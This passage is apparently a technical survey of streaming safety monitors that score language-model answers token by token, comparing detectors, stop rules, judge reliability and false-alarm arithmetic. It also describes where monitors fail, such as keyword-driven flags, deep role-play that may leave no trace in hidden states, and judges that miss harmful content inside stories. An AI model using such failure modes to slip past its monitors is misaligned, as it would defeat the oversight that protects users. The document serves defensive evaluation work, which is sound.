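The Streaming Content Monitor is a separate language model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It reads the prompt and then the answer as it is generated, giving each new token a probability of harm. To train it, Li, Sheng and colleagues needed labels for individual tokens. They tried comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one, and having a strong language model mark the harmful words, but neither approach gave labels they found reasonable.

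A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and software then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. If "Pour the acid into the jar" belonged to instructions for an attack, the software would mark "pour", "acid" and "jar" as harmful. The rule is easy to apply, but it is crude because the word "jar" is harmless in almost any other sentence.

Training combines three losses:

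loss = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_answer + β × L_logic

L_token compares each token's score with its label. L_answer trains a second scorer that judges the whole answer from its last token, and the researchers remove this scorer after training. L_logic connects the two scorers:

L_logic = −ln(1 − a + a × m)

Here a is the score for the whole answer and m is the highest score of any token. If a is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If m rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. The loss therefore trains the monitor to score at least one token as harmful when it scores the whole answer as harmful.

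L_logic has almost no effect when a is low, so it does little to discourage high token scores in harmless answers. As one would expect, removing it reduced both the 7-billion-parameter monitor's recall, from 97.2% to 92.4%, and its false-positive rate, from 2.3% to 0.7%.

In use, the monitor stops the answer once k tokens have scored above the threshold, whether or not they are consecutive. Li, Sheng and colleagues call this the delay-k rule. As k increased, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small k for children's services, where a miss is worse, and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people.

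Deciding early barely reduced the monitor's performance. At 1.5 billion parameters, its F1, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, was 97.9, compared with 98.2 for the classifier that read whole answers. At 7 billion parameters, the monitor scored 4.7 points higher than the whole-answer classifier, but that classifier was a weak baseline because it did worse than its 1.5-billion-parameter version. The monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. But all these tests used answers from the same data set as the training examples, and the monitor did much worse on other data.

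### A loss that expects harmless text first

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, trained a detector on labels for whole answers, without any token labels. The detector, from the technology company Alibaba, reads the protected model's hidden states instead of the text. Its training loss assumes that a harmful answer starts out harmless, turns harmful at some point and then stays harmful.

The loss treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, it penalises every change in the score and adds a further penalty for each drop. Suppose the harm scores at four points in an answer are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The average change is 0.27 and there are no drops. If the scores are 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the average change is 0.60 and the average drop is 0.17. The loss therefore favours a single step upwards,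 and the detector learns where to place it. The softmax-weighted loss described in the previous section also starts from whole-answer labels, but it doesn't assume any order of harmless and harmful text.

Kelp's assumption that the opening of an unsafe answer is harmless is often wrong. In a training set of 144,721 unsafe answers that Lenin and colleagues assembled, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. Wrong labels on ten tokens matter little in a long answer, since a model writing 50 tokens per second produces them in 0.2 seconds, but they could cover all of a very short one. The assumption that harm persists is easier to defend, because the user has already read the harmful instructions by the time a disclaimer appears at the end.

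Like the Iris Cyber Probe, Kelp keeps a running memory of the text. Learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how strongly new evidence replaces it. The memory starts from a summary of the prompt. The whole detector has 20 million parameters. The next table gives F1 scores for answers by Qwen3 8B to prompts from the WildGuard data set. In the right-hand column, one unsafe token is enough to flag the answer, as in a system that stops at the first flag.

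| Version of the detector | Verdict from the last token | Flag at any token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither memory nor new loss | 24.1 | 49.8 |
| Memory only | 84.3 | 50.9 |
| New loss only | 66.7 | 41.2 |
| Both (Kelp) | 84.6 | 83.3 |

With only the memory, the detector usually reached the right verdict by the end of an answer, but its earlier verdicts were too unstable to stop answers reliably. The new loss fixed this, but only when combined with the memory. Adding the loss helped much less on another set of prompts, S-Eval, where the score for flags at any token rose from 90.1 with the memory alone to 92.5 with both.

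Kelp scored 1.3 points lower on WildGuard and 0.4 lower on S-Eval when it judged answers as they were being written than when it judged them at the last token. It also beat several separate classifiers that read whole answers, although the comparison left out the strongest ones. Generating 1,024 tokens took 23.1 seconds with Kelp and 22.7 seconds without it.

Kelp needs training examples from the model it protects, or at least from a similar one. When protecting Qwen3 8B, a detector trained on answers from Qwen3 14B did nearly as well as one trained on Qwen3 8B's own answers, but one trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B did noticeably worse. The gaps were largest when the detector had to judge an answer before it was finished.

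*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from whole-answer labels but doesn't fix the labels of the opening in advance. During training, it refines its estimate of where the harm begins. It combines evidence from several layers, checks each token before releasing it, and has only 16 million trainable parameters.

### Reading an existing guard as it reads the answer

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that a guard trained to judge finished answers must already gather evidence of harm as it reads. If so, its hidden states should show when harmful text appears, even though nobody trained it to judge unfinished answers.

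To find this evidence, NExT-Guard uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Individual features often correspond to a recognisable concept, which makes them easier to use than the raw numbers. The researchers ran the guard on answers labelled safe or unsafe and recorded each feature's highest activation in each answer. They then calculated how well each feature j separates the two groups:

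s_j = (unsafe mean − safe mean) / (unsafe standard deviation + safe standard deviation)

If a feature averages 2.0 in unsafe answers and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4, s_j is 1.5. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest values. At each token, it multiplies each feature's activation by s_j, adds up the results, and stops the answer if the sum exceeds a threshold. The method needs labelled answers to choose the features, but not labels for individual tokens. Fang and colleagues call it training-free because it can reuse a published autoencoder, although they describe training one on Qwen3Guard for their experiments.

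Their comparison gives F1 scores for detecting harmful answers:

| Detector | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, whole answer | 63.2 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 61.7 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 75.7 |
| Streaming Content Monitor 7B | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| Kelp | 54.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.2 |

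NExT-Guard has the highest average, even though it takes its evidence from the whole-answer Qwen3Guard in the second row. Its lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two benchmarks, it trails that guard by an average of 2.9 points, close to the gap between Qwen3Guard's whole-answer and streaming versions. The SafeRLHF result may reflect the test setup, since other researchers measured an F1 of 90.9 for the same guard on SafeRLHF data.

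### A scorer inside the serving engine

That measurement comes from *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later project from the same Alibaba group as Kelp. PGuard runs inside SGLang, a serving engine, which is software that runs a language model for many users at once. Even a detector that does few calculations can slow a serving engine down, because the processors may have to wait for its result before starting the next token for every user in the batch.

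PGuard reads the protected model's hidden states at three layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. One version scores each token separately. Two others keep a memory of the answer, one as several running averages and one in a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which works much like Kelp's memory.

Each conversation is divided into labeled segments, a compromise between labeling every token and giving each answer a single label. The loss applies a segment's label only at selected positions near its end, when the segment's meaning is clear. The researchers trained the text detectors on about 229,000 samples and left the protected model unchanged. In the accuracy tests, PGuard calculated a score every ten tokens.

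Lin and colleagues ran the earlier detectors on the same tests. The table gives the average F1 on eight sets of answers, the average false-positive rate on two sets of harmless answers to dangerous-sounding questions, and the share of answers flagged in WildChat's real conversations.

| Detector | F1 | Harmless answers flagged | WildChat answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B, whole answer | 88.1 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
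| Qwen3Guard 8B, whole answer | 86.6 | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| PGuard with GRU, on Qwen3.5 9B | 86.0 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 83.0 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| PGuard without memory, on Qwen3.5 9B | 79.5 | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Streaming Content Monitor 7B | 78.2 | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| NExT-Guard, on Qwen3 8B | 63.4 | 44.1% | 8.1% |

PGuard with a GRU comes within 0.6 points of the Qwen3Guard model that judges whole answers and within 2.1 points of YuFeng-XGuard, another Alibaba guard, but it flags more harmless answers than either. Without the GRU, which serves as its memory, PGuard scores 6.5 points lower.

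The Streaming Content Monitor scored 97.3 on its own data set but 59.0 on answers to XSTest questions, so its near-perfect results don't carry over to other data. NExT-Guard's result is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues used the hidden states of a general model instead of those of a guard model, and had to choose the threshold themselves because no official settings were available. Fang and colleagues had reported F1 scores of 80 to 85 with the same general model on three benchmarks, so the change of model alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

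Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected at all, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of the tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. It increased the time per token by at most 3.1% on models with up to 122 billion parameters. Serving a second large guard model raised total resource use to as much as 2.7 times that of the protected model alone.

An operator has to train a new PGuard for each protected model, even when the models belong to the same family. Lin and colleagues tested it only on fixed collections of jailbreaks. They suspect that deep role-play might produce harmful text without leaving a clear trace in the hidden states.

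### Whether an early flag is foresight

Fang and colleagues tested whether detectors fire where unsafe content begins. Annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 answers whose unsafe passages were easy to locate, and the researchers compared the position of the first marked token with where each detector fired. NExT-Guard's flags were distributed much like the annotators' first marks. The Streaming Content Monitor and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard fired near the beginning of answers far more often than unsafe content began there.

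The researchers interpret these early flags as a reaction to keywords, but a detector that could predict harm would also flag an answer before its first unsafe token. Distinguishing these explanations requires harmless answers that contain the same keywords or respond to the same prompt. When an answer does turn harmful, stopping it early keeps the user from seeing the harmful part. The test also compared overall distributions, so it doesn't show how far a detector's flag was from the annotators' mark in any particular answer.

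Lenin and colleagues built a test from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A guard trained on ordinary data classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had learned to rely on the prompt, because nearly all the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token and it could do well from the prompt alone. It therefore flagged answers at or near the first token, whether they were refusals, safety lessons or harmful instructions. Other false alarms came from single words, such as "crack" in the name of a pastry or "kill" in "kill the lights".

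To correct this, the researchers trained the guard on another 106,043 answers. About half of the unsafe ones turned harmful only partway through, and many answers came in contrasting versions. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained guards raised the average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false alarms by 38%.

Other detectors learn to forecast how an unfinished answer will turn out. Like ProbGuard, StreamGuard (Kavumba and colleagues) learns from sampled continuations, but its continuations come from four language models instead of one.

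Of the 813 unsafe answers in which the start of the harm was marked, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the sentence where the harm began, and the streaming Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9%. Their false-positive rates on harmless answers to XSTest questions were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%. One would expect a detector with foresight to catch more harm without raising more false alarms. However, the harm in this test nearly always begins in the first sentence, so a detector that judged only the prompt could also do well.

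*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that many early flags are mistaken. Its system starts from the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard, which may block an answer at the word "overdose" even if the answer is about preventing one. When this guard flags an answer, a second copy with a small trained add-on predicts what the rest will be about, reasons about the whole answer and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both copies classify it as unsafe.

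GPT-4o wrote the training examples for the second copy, giving a forecast and a safety argument for each unfinished answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the forecasts with the real continuations so that the researchers could remove poor forecasts. Wang and colleagues also retrained the streaming guard itself with the part of this training signal that pointed in the same direction as ordinary safety training. They tested the system on GPT-4o with four kinds of jailbreak and four sets of sensitive but harmless requests.

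| System | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, whole answer | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, streaming | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Retrained streaming guard alone | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| Original streaming guard with reasoning | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| Both (FreoStream) | 12.5% | 7.2% |

Adding the forecast and reasoning to the retrained guard reduced wrongful refusals by three quarters, while the attack success rate rose by only half a percentage point. This suggests that many of the guard's early flags on harmless text were not sound forecasts, since reasoning about the continuation did not confirm them. However, the reasoning runs alongside the answer and can take up to 1,024 tokens, and the longer it takes, the more text the user may read before the system blocks the answer.

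### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

Even a very accurate token-level detector can stop a large share of harmless answers, because it makes so many decisions. Suppose it wrongly flags each harmless token with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that an answer of n tokens gets through without any flag is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

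If a detector stops an answer at the first token it flags, and it wrongly flags each harmless token with an independent probability of 0.1%, it will stop about 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To stop only 1% of them, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one token in 100,000.

A system can instead wait for several flags, as the delay-k rule does. The chance of at least k false flags is one minus the chance of having fewer than k:

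1 − Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of n. With p still at 0.1%, the shares of harmless answers stopped are:

| Length of answer | Stop at 1 flag | Stop at 3 flags | Stop at 5 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9.5% | 0.02% | Below 0.01% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 tokens | 99% | 88% | 56% |

As the bottom row shows, when flags are counted over the whole answer, a value of k that works for short answers fails for long ones because false flags accumulate. Requiring consecutive flags avoids most of this problem. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard requires two in a row, which under the same assumptions would stop only about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token answers.

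Real scores are correlated, so these numbers are only a guide. A harmless passage about poisons, for example, can raise the score of every token in it. Suppose false flags always came in runs of five tokens. At the same overall rate of 0.1%, about 18% of harmless 1,000-token answers would contain such a run. A system that stopped at the first flag would then stop fewer harmless answers than the table suggests, but one that required three or five flags would stop just as many as one that required a single flag.

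PGuard's scores are strongly correlated in this way. On S-Eval, more than 95% of the samples that its running-average version flagged had at least 20 consecutive tokens scoring above 0.5. Such long runs make correct flags more dependable, but if false flags last as long, waiting for a few more tokens will remove few of them.

Checking less often also leaves fewer chances for error. Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts, so their detector runs only at the end of each sentence. A 1,000-token answer with 50 sentences needs only 50 checks. If each check had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the system would stop about 5% of harmless answers, although the error rate per sentence may differ from the rate per token.

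Each extra flag that a rule requires before stopping an answer lets more text through. In the harmful answers that Li, Sheng and colleagues labelled, about a third of the words counted as harmful. At that density, even a detector that misses no harmful words needs about 15 words of text to raise five flags. A rule that needs a long run of flags can't stop a very short harmful answer, and average scores barely reflect this failure because such answers are rare in most test sets.

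Lenin and colleagues therefore required a rule that could stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Their rule stops the answer if a single token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70. Scores of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.80 would not stop it, because the two high scores are not consecutive.

### Halting, replacing or steering the answer

The simplest response to a flag is to stop the answer. This reliably prevents further harm, but a false alarm leaves the user with an incomplete answer. The system can also replace the answer with a standard refusal or, as some companies do, send the request to a weaker model.

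Li, Wu and colleagues tested using Kelp to replace flagged answers with a refusal. Replacing every answer flagged at any token lowered the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%, and replacing only those flagged at the last token lowered it to 3.1%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.74 to 7.66 when a flag at any token counted and to 7.69 when only the last token's did. In a live service, the user may have read part of an answer before it is replaced.

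In *SAFENUDGE*, Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) try to steer the answer back to safety. When the detector's score passes a threshold, the system removes the newest token and inserts a note that is hidden from the user. The note, written as if by the model, says that it was about to give an unsafe response and will now make sure the answer is safe. After the note, the system repeats the last few words of the answer so that the text continues smoothly, and the model carries on writing. In one example, an answer that had begun to explain credit card theft turned into general information about its dangers.

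The researchers tested two detectors: the guard model WildGuard and a small neural network that reads the hidden state of the latest token. To imitate a successful jailbreak, they forced Llama 3.1 8B to begin its answers to 260 harmful requests with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". They compared the method with self-reflection, in which the model reviews its finished answer and replaces an unsafe one with a refusal. IFEval measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

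| Method | Unsafe answers (judged by WildGuard) | Unsafe answers (judged by Llama Guard) | IFEval score | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.8% | 55.4% | 60.8% | 0.23 |
| SafeNudge with small network | 45.0% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 0.30 |
| SafeNudge with WildGuard | 41.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 0.24 |
| Self-reflection after the answer | 21.5% | 13.1% | 48.5% | 4.61 |

Steering about halved the share of unsafe answers, and self-reflection cut it by about three quarters. In one of these results, WildGuard was both detector and judge, which may have favoured it. With Llama Guard as the judge, the small network did slightly better.

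Most of the remaining harm probably comes from failed steering rather than missed detections. The small network caught 97% of unsafe examples in a separate test, and it usually flagged jailbroken answers within their first 5 to 20 tokens. Stopping answers when they were flagged would probably have left far fewer unsafe ones. The system also inserts only one note per answer, so it doesn't intervene again if the model later returns to the harmful topic.

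The note seems to work only if the model already tends to avoid harm. On a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training, SafeNudge lowered the share of unsafe answers from 98.5% to 93.5%, whichever detector it used. Self-reflection lowered it to 35.0% on the same model, because it replaces an unsafe answer instead of relying on the model to write a better one.

Steering's main advantage over halting is that a harmless answer that wrongly triggers the note can continue, perhaps with some loss of quality, instead of ending in a refusal. SafeNudge lowered the IFEval score by 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with about 12 for self-reflection. An operator could therefore accept a lower threshold for steering than for halting. But a method that leaves four in ten jailbroken answers unsafe can't replace halting for requests where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

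## How accuracy is measured and where the labels come from

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires labels that say which answers were harmful. In most studies of early detectors, these labels come from a classifier that reads the finished answer. Park and colleagues used the verdicts of Llama Guard 3 as labels, and ProbGuard was trained on a judge's verdicts on sampled continuations. Such studies are circular because they grade an early detector against the same kind of late detector it might replace.

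Suppose 40 of 100 answers are harmful. The judge labels 30 of those 40 as harmful, but it also labels 5 harmless answers as harmful. The table compares a perfect detector with one that copies the judge's labels.

| Detector | Real recall | Real false-positive rate | Recall measured against the judge | False-positive rate measured against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 15.4% |
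| Copy of the judge | 75% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |

When a test uses a judge's labels as the correct answers, a perfect detector scores worse than one that copies the judge, because each of the judge's mistakes counts as an error by the perfect detector. No early detector can beat the judge in such a test, since the judge's own labels always score perfectly. A detector trained on those labels also learns the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge tends to label harmful instructions inside stories as safe, the detector will learn to do the same.

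Random mistakes by the judge would lower every detector's score but mostly preserve the ranking. Systematic mistakes can reverse the ranking, because detectors that make the same mistakes score higher than they should.

### How often judges disagree with people

Some studies find that language models judge answers about as consistently as people do. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 randomly chosen answers and agreed with each other on 93.4%. Three language models agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1%, depending on the model and the expert. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4 matched the majority of three experts on 92% of 100 answers. A keyword search matched that majority on only 62%, and it counted more than half of the failed attacks as successes.

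A judge can have high overall agreement and still miss nearly all successful attacks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) put 100 harmful requests into each of nine jailbreak wrappers and collected 900 answers from each of two models. Eight general language models, all given the same instructions, then labelled every answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish.

| Judge | Complied: Qwen2.5 7B | Complied: Gemma 3 12B | Did not refuse: Qwen2.5 7B | Did not refuse: Gemma 3 12B |
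|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

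Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of Gemma's 900 answers as compliant, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78.0% of them because most were clear refusals. The three smallest judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasions, especially when the harmful content was part of a story. Gemini labelled 26 of Qwen's fictional answers as compliant, but Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of those as compliant. A study that used such a judge could report that a defence had worked when it had not.

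Even Gemini may have missed many successful jailbreaks. Four people labelled samples of the answers, and their labels imply that Qwen complied 27.1% of the time and Gemma 28.2%. Gemini's labels for the same answers give 16.5% and 14.9%. These rates are rough because each sample had fewer than 100 answers. Bin Safi tested only general models that replied with a single label, not fine-tuned guard models.

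A fine-tuned judge can err in the other direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark with three small prompted models on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. The last column gives the share of answers that each judge would report as harmful, calculated from the study's other figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share reported as harmful |
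|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Gao recommends multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the attacks that the judge missed. A full correction also divides by recall:

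corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision / recall

The two formulas give similar results for the HarmBench classifier, whose recall is close to 100%. For Qwen2.5 7B, multiplying by precision alone would lower an estimate that is already far too low. Both formulas require precision and recall measured on similar answers, so studying a new attack requires some new human labels.

Harmless text around a harmful answer also misled the prompted judges. Adding it without changing the harmful part reversed 57% to 100% of their correct "harmful" verdicts, but only 3.4% of the classifier's. Answers to jailbreaks often contain disclaimers or story elements, so this weakness can affect ordinary experiments too.

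Judges that grade an answer in parts tend to match human labels more often. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on 400 human-labeled answers. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer addresses each one. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the answers and had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The developers of JADES built this test set, but JADES also scored highest on a set from another group, with 95.2% agreement.

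That second set contained 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were successful jailbreaks. A judge that labelled every attack a failure would have been 77.9% accurate.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers produced by five kinds of attack on four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges did little better than guessing. JailJudge, one of the four, had a ROC-AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

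These results don't contradict the high agreement in *GuidedBench*, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Their study therefore shows only that judges do badly on contested answers. But those answers matter most when researchers compare two good detectors, since both will get the easy ones right.

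Some attacks also benefit from a judge's mistakes because they produce many answers. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, it would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

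Even the strongest guard models can disagree substantially. *MultiBreak* (2026) used Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard to judge the same multi-turn attacks, and the attack success rates from the two judges differed by about 30% for two of the protected models. The whole-answer and streaming versions of Qwen3Guard differ by only about three points of F1. If the labels come from a judge of this kind, a gap this small doesn't show whether the early or the late detector is better.

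Researchers can avoid much of the circularity without asking people to label everything. When two detectors classify an answer the same way, they are either both right or both wrong, so that answer can't affect which one is more accurate. If they disagree on 300 of 10,000 answers, people need to label only those 300 to find out which detector is more accurate. To measure how much harm both detectors miss, people would still need to label a sample of the rest.

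### What a flag is worth when harm is rare

Even with perfect labels, a low false-positive rate doesn't mean that most flags are correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how common harmful exchanges are:

precision = h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones.

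| Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 78% | 1% | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Higher recall would barely improve precision. If the detector in the middle row caught every harmful exchange, its precision would still be only 9%. Cutting its false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise precision to 49%.

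With automatic blocking at the rates in the middle row, the system interrupts about ten harmless exchanges for every harmful one it stops. An operator might accept this for weapons instructions, because the harm could be severe and only one harmless exchange in 1,000 is interrupted. It would be harder to justify for milder content. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system would interrupt about 128 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops.

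Cunningham and colleagues say an earlier Anthropic system was hard to deploy partly because it refused 0.38% of production traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 had been harmful, at most 2.6% of those refusals could have been correct.

Most of the work in human review is reading. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, the detector in the middle row creates 36.5 hours of work per million exchanges, and the one in the bottom row creates 336 hours. Reviewers using the bottom-row detector would spend about nine times as long and find fewer harmful exchanges.

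How useful a detector looks depends on the assumed share of harmful cases. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors for AI agents, and the best one had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In the test set, 8.1% of cases were harmful, so about 60% of that monitor's flags were correct. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 590 would be correct.

A test with no false positives may also be weak evidence of how well a detector handles rare harms. Anthropic reports that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of them in a preliminary test, with no false positives. But if a detector has no false positives on n harmless examples, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless examples without a false positive, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes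 about 30,000. Anthropic's test also used synthetic exchanges, which may be easier to classify than real ones.

### Comparing early and late detectors fairly

Researchers should compare the recall of early and late detectors at the same false-positive rate. ROC-AUC can't replace this comparison because it covers every threshold, including those that no operator would use. If 1% of harmless exchanges score above every harmful one and the other 99% score below every harmful one, the ROC-AUC is 0.99, but the detector catches no harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

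*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows a milder form of this problem in detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.879, but at a threshold that caught 80% of attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every correct one if 2% of cases were attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore recommends reporting recall for each family of attacks at a strict false-positive limit.

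Each check of an answer is another chance for a false alarm, so researchers should calculate the false-positive rate per answer, not per token or per check. They also need to measure the rate on new data after choosing the threshold, because the threshold may perform differently there. In the study of hijacked agents, a second detector with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks caught only 68.2% in the test.

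Both detectors should also process the same traffic, including harmless prompts that look like attacks, with answers from the same protected model. The precision of the first detector in the agent study would fall from 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary to 7.6% if 27% of them resembled attacks, and to 3.9% if all of them did. The stop rule from Park and colleagues likewise raised false alarms on harmless requests in attack wrappers but not on plain questions.

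It is best to report the false positive rate separately for ordinary traffic and for harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The first rate determines how many people a detector interrupts overall, and the second shows whether those interruptions fall mainly on certain users.

### Counting the harmful text that gets out

A flag on the first harmful word and a flag on the last word count equally toward recall, so a fair comparison must also record how much harmful text reached the user before the flag. One simple measure is the number of tokens displayed from the first harmful token until the flag. It requires human labels of where the harm begins, which few data sets include.

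In the 600-token answer from the first section, the harm begins at token 90. If nothing stops the answer, the user receives 511 tokens of harmful text, counting everything from that point on. Suppose an early detector catches 90% of such answers, always at token 108, while a late one catches 95%, but only at the end. The averages below include the answers that each detector misses.

| Detector and display | Recall | Average harmful tokens displayed | Added wait at 50 tokens per second |
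|---|---|---|---|
| Early, text shown immediately | 90% | 68 | None |
| Early, text held back by 20 tokens | 90% | 51 | 0.4 s |
| Late, text shown immediately | 95% | 511 | None |
| Late, whole answer held back | 95% | 26 | 12 s |

The late detector has higher recall than the early one, but it lets through either the most harmful text in the table or the least, depending only on how the service displays the answer. If the service shows text immediately, the early detector prevents far more harm. If users can wait 12 seconds, the late detector lets through about half as much harmful text as the early detector does with a short delay.

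An average token count doesn't measure how dangerous the leaked text is, since a single line with the right temperature or quantity may be more dangerous than a page of background. It also doesn't distinguish many short leaks from a few complete answers. Alongside the average, researchers could report the share of answers in which the user received at least one usable harmful detail.

*StepShield* is one of the few benchmarks that score timing. It measures how often a monitor intervenes early, as well as recall and the false-positive rate, and its best monitor scored 89% on early intervention. By contrast, the probe test by Cunningham and colleagues gave a flag the same credit wherever it appeared in the answer.

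### How detectors lose accuracy as attacks change

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on when researchers collected the attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* tests this with about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month's prompts and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

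They then retrained the detector every week on new prompts. In one version, people supplied the correct labels. In the other, the detector was trained on the labels it had assigned itself.

| Training | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% |

Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could still detect most of the next week's attacks. It also needed a long enough first training period. When that period was only one week, self-labelling gave a recall of 97.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that the researchers never retrained.

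Two features of the data probably made retraining easier than it would be in a live service. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates. The researchers sampled these repeatedly according to their popularity on a website and combined them with different harmful requests. Jailbreaks also made up about one prompt in six. If only one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would label about ten harmless prompts as jailbreaks for every real one. Most of the jailbreak examples it was then retrained on would be harmless prompts.

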